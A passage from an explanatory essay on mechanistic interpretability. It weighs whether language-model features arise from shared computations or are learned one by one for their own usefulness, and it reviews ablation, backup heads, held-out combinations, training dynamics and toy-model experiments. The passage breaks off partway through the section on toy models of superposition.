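# Why language models learn the features they do: shared computations or separately useful features

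## The question and the two answers

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside trained neural networks to learn how the networks compute their outputs. Much of their work concerns features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally. They have found features in language models for German text, for the Golden Gate Bridge, and for the word "the" in a mathematical text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a philosophical survey of the field, puts the number of features in one commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in the millions. These features appeared during training, without any programmer writing them, and there are two broad explanations of why.

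One answer is that the network learned a reusable computation that produces many of its features. The other is that training produced each feature because that feature, by itself, improved the network's predictions. The difference matters for predicting how a network will behave on new inputs. If the features all come from one computation, a list of them can be correct but is a poor guide to what the network will do in cases the list doesn't cover.

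### Inside a language model

Developers train a language model on one task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1/100 gives a loss of 4.6. The model's weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it computes. Gradient descent, the training algorithm, changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

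Activations are the numbers that the network computes from each text, layer by layer, using weights that stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is one slot in a layer, and its activation is a single number. Most current language models are transformers, in which every token position has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its result back to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while the other layers work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into its prediction.

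A residual stream of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and its position can be measured along any direction in that space. Most researchers think of a feature as such a direction. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) write a feature at a given layer and position as the inner product ⟨*w*, *r*⟩ of a fixed vector *w* and the residual stream *r*, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. If *w* is the direction for German, a large value means that the network represents the text as German.

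A *d*-dimensional space can hold at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, yet models seem to represent far more than *d* features. The standard explanation is superposition, in which feature directions overlap slightly, leaving room for many more of them. Because of this overlap, activating one feature also faintly activates others, which is called interference. Interference stays low as long as only a few features are active at once. Most features are irrelevant to any given passage; for example, a passage about the Eiffel Tower rarely involves quantum physics.

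Superposition spreads a feature over many neurons, so researchers learn little by reading neurons one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network for undoing this overlap. It learns to rewrite an activation vector *a* as a sum, *a* ≈ *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + …, where the directions *f* come from a list much longer than *d* and a penalty keeps nearly all the coefficients *c* at zero for any one text. Each entry in the list is called a latent. A latent is only a candidate for something the model uses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs get similar scores on common measures whether the model's weights are trained or random.

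Researchers also use probes and ablation. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict some property from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. Ablation means removing or neutralising part of the network, a feature, or a training signal and measuring what gets worse.

### The unit that training rewards

On the individual-selection account, a language model learns a feature for "the" in mathematical text because the feature improves its predictions. Almost any noun can follow "the" in ordinary prose, but in a proof "following" or "set" becomes much more likely. A network that detects "the" in a mathematical context therefore predicts the next word a little better, and "the" is so common that even tiny improvements add up.

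On the shared-computation account, the network has learned a more general mechanism, perhaps one that combines the current word with the topic of the passage. This mechanism produces a direction for "the" in mathematics, but also for "of" in mathematics and "the" in cooking, whether or not each combination is useful. With ten words and ten topics, it would produce a hundred such features.

Some rough bookkeeping makes the disagreement more exact. Let *s*ᵢ be the amount by which feature *i*, taken alone, lowers the loss, and let *c* be the cost of a mechanism dedicated to it, in weights and in interference. On the individual-selection account, *s*ᵢ > *c* for every feature in the group. On the shared-computation account, a single mechanism of cost *C* yields all *n* features, and it is worth having whenever *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ > *C*. Some of the *s*ᵢ can then be far smaller than *c*, or zero. (Gradient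 descent never draws up such a balance. It follows the local slope of the loss, so the inequalities describe which features could pay their way and leave open how training reached them.)

Both accounts say that usefulness drives training, but they differ on whether training rewards a whole computation or a single feature. The general point about usefulness is often worded in a way that already assumes the single feature. Beckmann and Queloz, for example, write that a model learns only distinctions that help it predict the next token. Taken literally, that is the individual-selection account. But they also describe networks that stop relying on memorised facts and arrive at a compact circuit (a group of connected parts that together carry out one computation) linking those facts. In that case, training rewards the whole circuit.

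The literal version is already too strong for a single position in a text. Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of the immediate next token doesn't compute it. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if training builds a feature because it is useful at position 50, the model will tend to compute it at position 5 as well, even if it is useless there. They call this circuit sharing. It shows that a model can compute a feature where it doesn't help, but it doesn't establish the shared-computation account, because the feature is still useful at some other position. The stronger claim is that a model might learn a feature along with related ones even though it isn't useful enough across all positions to have been learned alone.

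### What a feature does and where it came from

If researchers ablate a feature and the model gets worse at French, they have learned something about the feature's role in the finished model. To conclude that training produced the feature because it helps with French, they would also need evidence about how the feature developed during training.

Rofin and colleagues describe most earlier work on features as "teleological" because it explains a feature by its role in the trained model's algorithm, with little attention to the gradient signal that produced it. Naomi Saphra, who studies language models during training, made a similar criticism in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She compares explanations based only on the finished model to just-so stories about how the leopard got its spots. Some structures in a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone,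 because they were useful early in training but no longer do anything. Some may have been necessary steps towards something else, as light sensing had to come before the complex eye. Others may be side effects that never had a function.

Saphra's best example comes from image classifiers, where individual neurons often respond strongly to one class of image, such as cats. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she recounts that performance improved when researchers intervened during training to stop these selective neurons from forming. The example shows that a network can form structure that is easy to notice and interpret but that its task does not require, though nothing follows directly about language models.

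The reverse mismatch is also possible. A feature could first appear as a by-product of some shared computation, and later layers could then start to use it. Ablating it at the end of training would damage the model, although the feature did not appear because it was useful. Damage from ablation is therefore compatible with either account of origin. So is the absence of damage, since a feature that training once rewarded may no longer be used. Damage can also mislead about a feature's present role. Saphra points out that a neuron may interact strongly with much of the network, so that switching it off harms the model's French for reasons that have little to do with French.

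Saphra acknowledges in the essay that studying the finished model can still settle simple claims, such as which neurons respond to which properties. Saphra also acknowledges that observing training alone won't settle causal claims. Those require interventions, and to explain how features originate, the interventions have to change the training itself.

### Red cubes and blue eggs

So far, features have sounded countable. Lawrence Chan, who used to work in mechanistic interpretability, has an example that makes counting them seem much more problematic.

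A network sorts pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One layer represents colour and shape, and the next layer uses both to identify the type of object. The colour direction is *u*, with blue positive and red negative, and the shape direction is *v*, with egg positive and cube negative. A blue egg is at *u* + *v*, a blue cube at *u* − *v*, a red egg at −*u* + *v* and a red cube at −*u* − *v*. Researchers examine the network on twenty pictures. How many features does the first of these layers have?

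Three descriptions of the layer account for what the network does on the twenty pictures. The obvious one has two features, colour and shape, which are the variables in the program that the network runs. Another has four features, one for each type of picture, with exactly one active on any picture. The third has a separate feature for each of the twenty pictures, which amounts to a lookup table.

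An SAE might well favour the descriptions with more features. The two-feature description needs two active latents for every picture, while the four-feature one needs only one, and the sparsity penalty favours fewer active latents. Chan adds that the network may also represent minor clues, such as a furry surface that makes "blue egg" more likely. These can push the four points out of their common plane, so that colour and shape alone no longer reconstruct the activations well. He finds it plausible that an SAE given increasing numbers of latents would go from two features to four and then to twenty. He did not test this thought experiment with an SAE.

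In Chan's example, training rewarded features for colour and shape, and "red cube" is a name for one combination of the two. Someone who saw only the four-feature description could reasonably but wrongly assume that training had rewarded a feature for red cubes. A different network, with four separately learned detectors, could get the same description from the same twenty pictures, so the description can't be used to distinguish the two networks. Chan expects algorithms built on different features to generalise differently, so the networks' behaviour on other pictures might distinguish them.

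Chan traces part of the confusion to three definitions that researchers use without always distinguishing them:

- Asked for a definition, they tend to answer that features are the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, the variables one would recover by decompiling it.
- In practice they mean a salient property of the input that the model represents, where changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in a sensible way.
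- In theoretical work they often just assume that the features exist. The standard toy models of superposition receive their features ready-made, as part of the input.

Features like "German text" fit the second definition. People who ask where features come from keep returning to the first, which is very hard to meet. Chan illustrates this with a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), where researchers have given three accounts of the primitives in one layer. He and others first thought the layer multiplied sines and cosines. He later conjectured that it multiplied *x* and *y* indirectly, by approximating (*x* + *y*)²/4 and (*x* − *y*)²/4 and taking the difference, which equals *xy*. Further work found that the layer was approximating a trigonometric integral. As far as Chan knows, the only features anyone can firmly call true primitives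 come from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

He proposes placing features on a spectrum. Pure memorisation, with a feature for each input, is at one end, and the primitives, here colour and shape, are at the other. Case analysis is in the middle. It groups inputs that the network treats alike into classes, such as the four types of object. When a tool that sorts inputs into cases finds a cluster of features in the middle of the spectrum, the network may be using a shared computation that the tool has split into cases, or it may have only the separate features.

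### Whether there is a list at all

Chan's example has a right answer because he specified the program. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that real networks generally contain a list of features to find. Smith (2024), *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions the combination of two assumptions. The first is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on "atoms", each a direction in activation space. The second is that each atom has a single meaning that a human could understand on its own. If both held, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

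Smith accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, and thinks the evidence for it is good. The stronger claim is hard to apply even to ordinary concepts, because it is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of breeds. A network may also have variables that describe nothing in its input, like the counter in a program's loop, which makes sense only to someone who knows what the loop is for.

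Smith's deeper objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system need not explicitly store everything it knows. Knowledge can be tacit, present only in how the system behaves. Suppose that the chess program AlphaZero rates one move above another because of a search two hundred moves deep. The rating appears as a variable at the end, but the reasons for it may be spread over the search and not exist anywhere as a readable item. Some knowledge has to be tacit anyway, because a stored rule about knights needs machinery to apply it, and that machinery can't depend on further stored rules forever. Smith therefore suggests that the usual order may be backwards, and that circuits could come first, with features as an occasional by-product of what the circuits do.

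The regress argument works against the claim that *everything* is explicit, but a great deal could still be, and Smith doesn't measure how much. A reader of the essay asked which experiment could distinguish a network without atomic features from one whose atomic features humans can't interpret. Smith answered that a structure that clearly serves some algorithmic function but doesn't fit the feature model would be strong counter-evidence. He conceded that a vague hypothesis is hard to refute. In a later review of his own essay, he wished he had been bolder and called the hypothesis wrong.

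If Smith is right, the individual-selection account has the bigger problem. Where a capability is tacit, there is no feature for training to have selected, so that account has nothing to apply to. The shared-computation account adapts more easily because it already treats many features as by-products. But claims about proportions, such as "most features come from shared computations", are meaningless without a definite list of features to count. If a probe finds a direction for some property, and intervening on that direction changes the model's behaviour, we can still ask why training produced it, because that question assumes only the weak claim that Smith accepts.

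Descriptions that stop short of the primitives can also be useful. Chan says he argued in early 2024 that SAEs would be useless if all they did was case analysis, but has since changed his mind. Programmers debug by dividing inputs into classes and testing each class. If a network's internals differ between red cubes and blue eggs but stay much the same within each type, someone can check the network for a fault by testing four cases instead of every possible picture. In his later review, Smith also values SAEs as approximate tools for exploration, but he doesn't treat their latents as the network's true variables. Sometimes there is no compact rule to find. Chan gives the example of celebrities' birth dates, which a network presumably has to memorise one at a time.

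## What each answer predicts and how to test it

Suppose a network could learn a feature for any of 50 words in any of 20 contexts, such as "the" in mathematics or "of" in cooking, which makes 1,000 possible features. Suppose also that it learns something only if that reduces the loss by more units than the units of capacity it uses. A separate detector for one feature uses 1 unit of capacity and reduces the loss by 0.01 units, so individual selection produces none of the features. A shared computation that can combine any word with any context uses 5 units of capacity. Together the 1,000 features reduce the loss by 10 units, so the network learns the shared computation and gets all of them with it.

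The saving *s*ᵢ from feature *i* is *p*ᵢΔᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is how often the feature is relevant and Δᵢ is how much it reduces the loss each time. A separate detector therefore has a net benefit if *p*ᵢΔᵢ > *c*ᵢ, and a shared computation does if Σ *p*ᵢΔᵢ > *C*.

Even then, a few separate detectors could be the better bargain. Suppose that three of the features saved 3 units each and the other 997 saved only 1 unit between them. The total is still 10, so the shared computation leaves a profit of 5. But three separate detectors would cost 3 and save 9, for a profit of 6. The shared computation comes out ahead only if

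Σ *p*ᵢΔᵢ − *C* > Σ max(0, *p*ᵢΔᵢ − *c*ᵢ),

where the right-hand side is the profit from building a detector for every feature that pays for itself. Sharing does best when many features each save a little.

### What sets the cost

In a real network, the cost of a feature depends on what else could use the same capacity. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked this out for a simple network that learns a mixture of regression tasks. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task times the variance that the feature explains, and the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility. A new feature gets a place only if its utility is higher than that of the weakest feature already there. Wider networks have weaker features at the margin, so capacity is cheaper in them. (Their tasks have no features in common, so the model can't say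 when sharing would win.)

If capacity were plentiful enough in the invented network, the penalty for each detector might be 0.004 instead of 1. A thousand separate detectors would then carry a penalty of 4, less than that of the shared computation, and the network would learn the same 1,000 features separately.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, measured a trade-off of this kind in small transformers, although between whole strategies and not between features. In one of their tasks, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of *D* urns, and the network predicts the next ball. It can memorise all *D* urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the mix directly from the balls drawn so far. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns, but it gets more complex as *D* grows. They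 modelled the log-odds in favour of memorising as

γ*N*¹⁻ᵅΔ*L* − Δ*K*,

where *N* is now the number of training steps, Δ*L* is memorising's advantage in loss, Δ*K* is a measure of its extra complexity, and γ and α are constants. After fitting three constants in all, they could predict the networks' outputs closely throughout training. Networks that saw many urns tended to use the general method, and wider networks memorised more.

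Ablations of the finished network and experiments on its training could help show whether it learned its 1,000 features together or separately.

### Removing a part that many features might share

The most direct test is to ablate a component that might do the combining and count how many of the 1,000 features fail. If the features share one computation, nearly all of them should fail together. If each has its own detector, removing any small component should break only a few.

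The component must combine words with contexts. Every detector for "the" depends on the network's representation of that word, so erasing the representation would break all 20 features even if the network had learned each one separately. Researchers also need to check features outside the family, because a failure that extends to everything the network does isn't evidence about one family. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interventions can push a model into states it never encountered in training, where it behaves in unusual ways.

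The opposite error is probably more common. The features may survive because another part of the network compensates for the missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model is ablated, a later layer appears to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation across the whole range of pretraining text, though it was imperfect and noisy.

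The best-known case involves the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the small language model GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads (units within the attention layers) help to write the correct name to the output. The undamaged model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A researcher who ablated only the three main heads would therefore badly underestimate them, and one who ablated a single backup might conclude that it did nothing.

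Gong and colleagues address this by measuring each candidate in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then ranking candidates by how much their effect grows. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. So the backups are specific to the heads they compensate for. In the invented example, researchers should repeat the count after removing both the suspected shared part and its backups.

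Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons. At λ = 1 it has its normal value, at λ = 0 it is neutral, and at λ = −1 it has the value that goes with the opposite verdict. Between these points, the contribution *E* of a typical later component followed a straight line,

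*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ,

where *own* is the part of its contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. If γ is negative, the component pulls against the main neurons even in the undamaged model. An ablation weakens the signal, so the component pulls less hard, which looks like repair. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. (They had chosen components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.)

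The two papers can be reconciled because they rely on different evidence. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part if one examines only activations, gradients and single ablations in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues also used the weights, which let them predict fairly well how strongly each component would respond.

These results also make it harder to choose an ablation method. Setting a neuron to zero, setting it to its average and replacing its value with one from another text correspond to different values of λ, which vary from prompt to prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zeroing and replacement gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A count of failed features is more trustworthy if it stays similar across several ablation methods and strengths.

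Researchers can also run the test in reverse with activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one text into the network while it processes another. If the first text's features then appear, the component is enough to produce them, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that other routes might be enough too. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that patching can also change behaviour through a direction that the undisturbed network doesn't use. Patching can therefore overstate a component's role, whereas ablation can understate it.

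A count of failed latents partly depends on the SAE, because an SAE can split or merge features. It seems safer to choose the 1,000 word-and-context pairs in advance and test each the same way.

### Removing one member of the family

Researchers can also disable whatever computes the feature for "the" in mathematics and check whether related features still work. Deleting only the feature's output direction would reveal little, because the other 999 features could survive under either explanation. If the feature has its own detector, disabling that detector should remove only that feature. If a shared computation combines a signal for the word with a signal for the context, disabling its handling of "the" and of mathematics should also break the other 19 features for "the" and the other 49 for mathematics in the 50-by-20 grid of words and contexts.

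More than one unit often produces the same feature. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model with a unit that separates function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating the unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. But removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. The information was important, but many units carried it, so the model didn't depend on any one of them.

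Removing one feature's direction can also weaken other features, because features in superposition overlap. Suppose that two feature directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.1. Removing one lowers the reading of the other by 0.1², or 1%. If the inner product is 0.8, the reading falls by 64%, and the other feature may well stop working even if a separate mechanism produces it. Separate mechanisms can produce features that overlap this much. For example, mathematicians and physicists use "the" in similar ways, so separate detectors for "the" in the two contexts might well end up with similar directions. A whole family of features can copy a symmetry in the data in this way, which makes the family look more like the product of one mechanism than it is.

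Neither ablation test shows how the features originated. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, for example, networks trained on a moderate number of urns first used the general method and later memorised the urns. An ablation at the end of training would have revealed only the memorised urns.

### Leaving combinations out of the training data

To test how the features originate, experimenters might withhold 100 of the 1,000 combinations of word and context from training, choosing them so that each word still appears in 18 contexts and each context still has 45 words. A shared computation should still handle the missing combinations. If the model learns a separate detector for each combination, it should have none for the missing ones, because nothing in training rewarded detecting them.

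The example also predicts a threshold at 500 withheld combinations. Each remaining combination adds a benefit of 0.01, and the shared computation is worthwhile only if the total benefit exceeds 5. If experimenters withhold fewer than 500 combinations, the network should have all 1,000 features, and if they withhold more, the whole family should disappear at once. Separate detectors would disappear one by one, as the training examples for each are withheld.

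*The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) found a threshold in simplified networks that have to connect several kinds of input to several kinds of output. Pathways that share more structure learn faster, so they come to dominate. Shared representations dominated reliably once training covered roughly 40% of the possible input-output routes, and the networks then handled routes they had never seen. This threshold comes from differences in learning speed rather than a trade-off, so we can infer little about language models from the 40% figure. But the result does show that a failed test can be ambiguous. A network that doesn't fill in the missing combinations may be incapable of sharing, or it may have seen too few combinations for shared representations to dominate. The networks also did very well on the trained routes at every scale of initial weights but generalised to the other routes only at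 some scales, so good performance on trained combinations can't replace testing on the missing ones.

A linear probe can also detect the withheld combination when the network has never combined the word and the context. Suppose the network stores them separately, so that the activation along one direction is 1 when the word is "the" and 0 otherwise, and the activation along another is 1 when the text is mathematical and 0 otherwise. Their sum is 2 for "the" in mathematical text and at most 1 for everything else, so a probe that adds them and applies a threshold of 1.5 would detect the combination perfectly. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that later layers respond to the combination in a way that their separate responses to the word and the context don't explain.

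SAEs can cause the opposite mistake, because their latents depend on the text used to train them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case where SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them. If experimenters trained the SAE on the same reduced data as the network, a missing latent for "the" in mathematics might only mean that the SAE's training data contained no examples of it.

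### The order in which features appear

The features in a family usually differ in frequency, so comparing when they appear during training is another way to test the two accounts. Suppose "the" in mathematics occurs a hundred times as often as "thus" in cooking. If the model learns each feature separately, the feature for "the" should appear much earlier, whereas if both come from one computation, they should appear at about the same time.

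Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the clearest version of the first prediction in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that networks learn discrete skills in order of usefulness, and that each skill takes up the same amount of capacity. In one version of the model, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is how often the skill is needed, so "thus" in cooking, needed a hundredth as often, would take a hundred times as long. They tested the idea on 500 artificial subtasks, in each of which the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. The most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Networks with more data or more neurons learned more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and loss on each subtask fell abruptly after a plateau. The subtasks used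 randomly chosen bits and had little computation to share, so the experiment shows how networks learn separately useful features when there is little opportunity for sharing.

Other processes can produce similar timings. A thousand separate detectors might appear together because they all depend on the same prerequisite, such as a reliable signal for the topic of a text. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that broad training can supply prerequisites for a narrower skill. In the "domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), networks learn skills one after another, and the *n*th skill arrives at a time proportional to *n* instead of 1/*p*. The order alone therefore doesn't show that each skill was learned independently at a speed set by its own frequency. Even in a shared computation, rare members may lag behind if the network is slow to learn a good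 representation of a rare word such as "thus".

Forgetting can also delay rare features. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task from networks for up to 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little about the task each time they saw it, then forgot it while training on more common tasks. Wider networks kept enough to build on. In language models with up to 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned tasks that were both rare and complex. Comparing models of different sizes might therefore be more informative than looking at timing within one model. If features are selected individually, larger models should add the rarer members of the family a few at a time, whereas the whole family should appear at one size if its members share a computation.

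Loss curves are a poor guide to when features appear. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually built internal features well before their loss dropped and they suddenly mastered the whole task. In language models, Michaud and colleagues found that predictions of most tokens improve at several model sizes, which suggests that each prediction depends on several skills. Researchers therefore need to look for the features themselves in copies of the network saved at different points in training.

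### Blocking part of the training signal

Experimenters could also keep the training data the same but ignore the loss on any token that follows "the" in mathematical texts. The network would still read "the" in those texts but would not be trained directly to predict the next token. A separate detector that existed only for that prediction should no longer form. The shared computation should still form, because the other 999 features save 9.99 units, nearly twice the amount needed to justify it.

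Training can reward a feature in more than one way. Later positions can read the feature through attention, so it might survive because it helps with predictions further along in the text. Experimenters could test this by blocking that signal as well and retraining again. Rofin and colleagues use retraining of this kind on networks that learn the board game Othello. If either signal is enough to produce the feature, it will survive unless experimenters block both at once, much as a behaviour survives when they ablate only the main heads and leave the backups.

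Retraining may also add or remove features unrelated to the blocked signal, because the network can use the capacity it no longer needs for the blocked predictions to learn others. A useful control is to block an equally large but unrelated part of the signal. Experimenters should also retrain from several random starting points, since Michaud and colleagues suspected that a network's initial weights affect which skills it learns.

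### Shared signals with separate lookups

A network could also learn 20 shared context signals and, for each context, a separate lookup entry for every word. The signal for mathematics would switch on 50 entries, but each entry would have had to be useful enough on its own for the network to learn it.

The tests would then give apparently contradictory results. Ablating the mathematics signal would break 50 features at once, as if they came from a shared computation, but ablating the entry for "the" would leave the other features intact. The feature for "the" in mathematics wouldn't appear if experimenters withheld that combination from training or blocked the reward for it. The 50 features would appear only after the context signal, in order of frequency.

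This arrangement also makes it harder to measure how useful each feature is, because a feature for "the" in mathematics is useless until the network can recognise mathematics. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) raises the general question of whether the usefulness of one skill depends on which others are present, much as the effect of one genetic mutation can depend on another. If it does, *p*ᵢΔᵢ changes during training.

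*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) mathematically derives a mixed outcome for small networks with ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. A pathway common to all contexts learns fastest, and context-dependent pathways then learn what it doesn't. In the case studied, each context-dependent pathway serves two contexts, because pathways for a single context learn too slowly to compete.

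In another possible mixture, separate detectors correct a shared computation. If the shared computation predicts "the" in mathematics only roughly, and the combination is common enough, a dedicated detector for the remaining error could be worth learning. Ablating the shared computation would then break the rare features but leave some of the most common ones partly working.

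## Training tasks in which the experimenter sets how useful a feature is

Nobody knows in advance how much a single feature will lower a language model's loss. In an artificial task, experimenters can set this by choosing which properties of the input help with the task and how reliably they help. Most such tasks leave little room for a shared computation, so they mainly test the individual-selection account's prediction that a feature's own usefulness determines how likely a network is to represent it.

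### Colour, shape and texture

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures of single objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. They used one property as the label and made the other two statistically unrelated to it. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes to read each of the three properties from the upper layers. For comparison, they also trained probes on networks with random weights.

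The randomly initialised networks already represented colour, shape and texture before training. In an untrained AlexNet, a probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer (a layer that processes an image patch by patch), shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. In a second set of images, each a large letter made of small copies of another letter, probes on the same layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. The figure for ResNet-50, the study's other architecture, was about 25%.

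Training made the useful property easier to decode, unless probes already decoded it with 100% accuracy. It made the useless properties harder to decode, but accuracy on them stayed above chance. So a probe that finds colour in a network trained to classify shapes has found a feature that training weakened. Neither shared computation nor separate usefulness explains such a feature, because it comes from the input and the architecture. Before explaining a feature by what training rewarded, researchers should check that it is stronger than in a randomly initialised network.

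Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on data in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. The networks represented one property much better than the other. They favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, and how easily probes could decode these properties from untrained networks followed the same order. The less favoured property was sometimes represented more weakly than in an untrained network. A property's usefulness depended on what else the network had learned, because once a network can classify by colour, also using shape does not improve its predictions.

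That explanation doesn't cover their next experiment, in which the network relied more on the less useful of two features. Each input was 32 bits long. Half the bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one based on XOR (true when exactly one of two things is true). The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time.

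Guessing gives a loss of 0.69. On new inputs, the best predictor that uses only the easy feature has a loss of 0.50, and the best that uses only the hard feature has a loss of 0.33, so the hard feature reduces the loss by nearly twice as much. The networks had only 256 training examples, which may have made the hard feature especially difficult to learn. Still, the result shows that *s*ᵢ, the saving from a feature, isn't enough to predict whether training finds it. With an XOR feature, gradient descent probably has little slope to follow at the start, because none of the individual bits correlates with the label.

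In this experiment, probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless, but they could read the hard one reliably only when the network used it. Nonlinear probes did little better. Finding a hard feature with a probe is therefore much better evidence that training produced it than finding an easy one.

### Ten times the variance for the same job

In those experiments, features competed to predict one label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. In the simplest case, a network reads 32 bits and has to report the value of one particular bit (easy) and whether the sum of four other bits is odd (hard). The two features are independent, and the network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs.

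They measured a feature's prominence by how much of the variation in a layer's activations its value could predict:

*R*² = 1 − (variation left after predicting from the feature) / (total variation).

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the outputs and the hard one about 5%. From that layer onwards, the two features are used in the same way, since a linear output reads each of them.

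A feature with a tenth of the variance of another can affect the output just as much, because its effect also depends on the weights applied to it. If the easy feature moves the activations by ±1 along its direction and the hard one moves them by ±0.32 along another, their variances are 1 and about 0.1. An output weight about three times as large gives the hard feature the same effect. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that both directions controlled the outputs. Moving the activations along either direction flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller movement.

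They traced the difference to two causes. The first is the order of learning. When they trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, although the easy feature still dominated. The second is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which leave different intermediate patterns in the activations. For example, it can compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To account for this, they counted the variance explained by all the possible patterns of the hard feature's four input bits. The gap vanished when they both made this correction and trained the hard feature first.

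The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was improving on the hard feature. This growth had little to do with how well the network computed the easy feature.

Features present in 50% of inputs also took up more variance than features present in 10%. A yes-or-no feature with probability *q* has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%, so the rarer feature would explain less variance even if it moved the activations just as far. Computing it is also less useful, because a network that always predicts "absent" is right 90% of the time. The comparison between easy and hard features is cleaner because each is present half the time.

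Prominence also doesn't reliably indicate which feature was easiest to learn. In ResNets that learned to report colour, shape and texture together, shape took up the most variance, although the networks learned colour first. In transformers, features reported earlier in the output took up more variance, as did features with more possible values. Training to convergence with Adam, a common optimiser, and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) even produced a slight bias towards hard features.

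This matters for anyone who looks for features by looking for large signals. Lampinen and colleagues simplified one network by keeping only its principal components, the directions with the most variance. Two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. They warn that SAEs may have a similar bias. SAEs are trained to reduce errors in reconstructing the activations, and leaving out a low-variance feature adds little error. Whether a feature's latent is prominent or missing is therefore only weak evidence of how useful the feature is. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, though Lampinen and colleagues cite broadly compatible results from an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

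### Dropped, overlapping or on its own

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote usefulness into the loss as a number. Their network receives a list of *n* features, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Each has the value 0 with probability *S*, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then recover it:

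*h* = *Wx*, and *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction for feature *i*. If training shrinks that column to zero, the network has dropped the feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants. The loss is the average of

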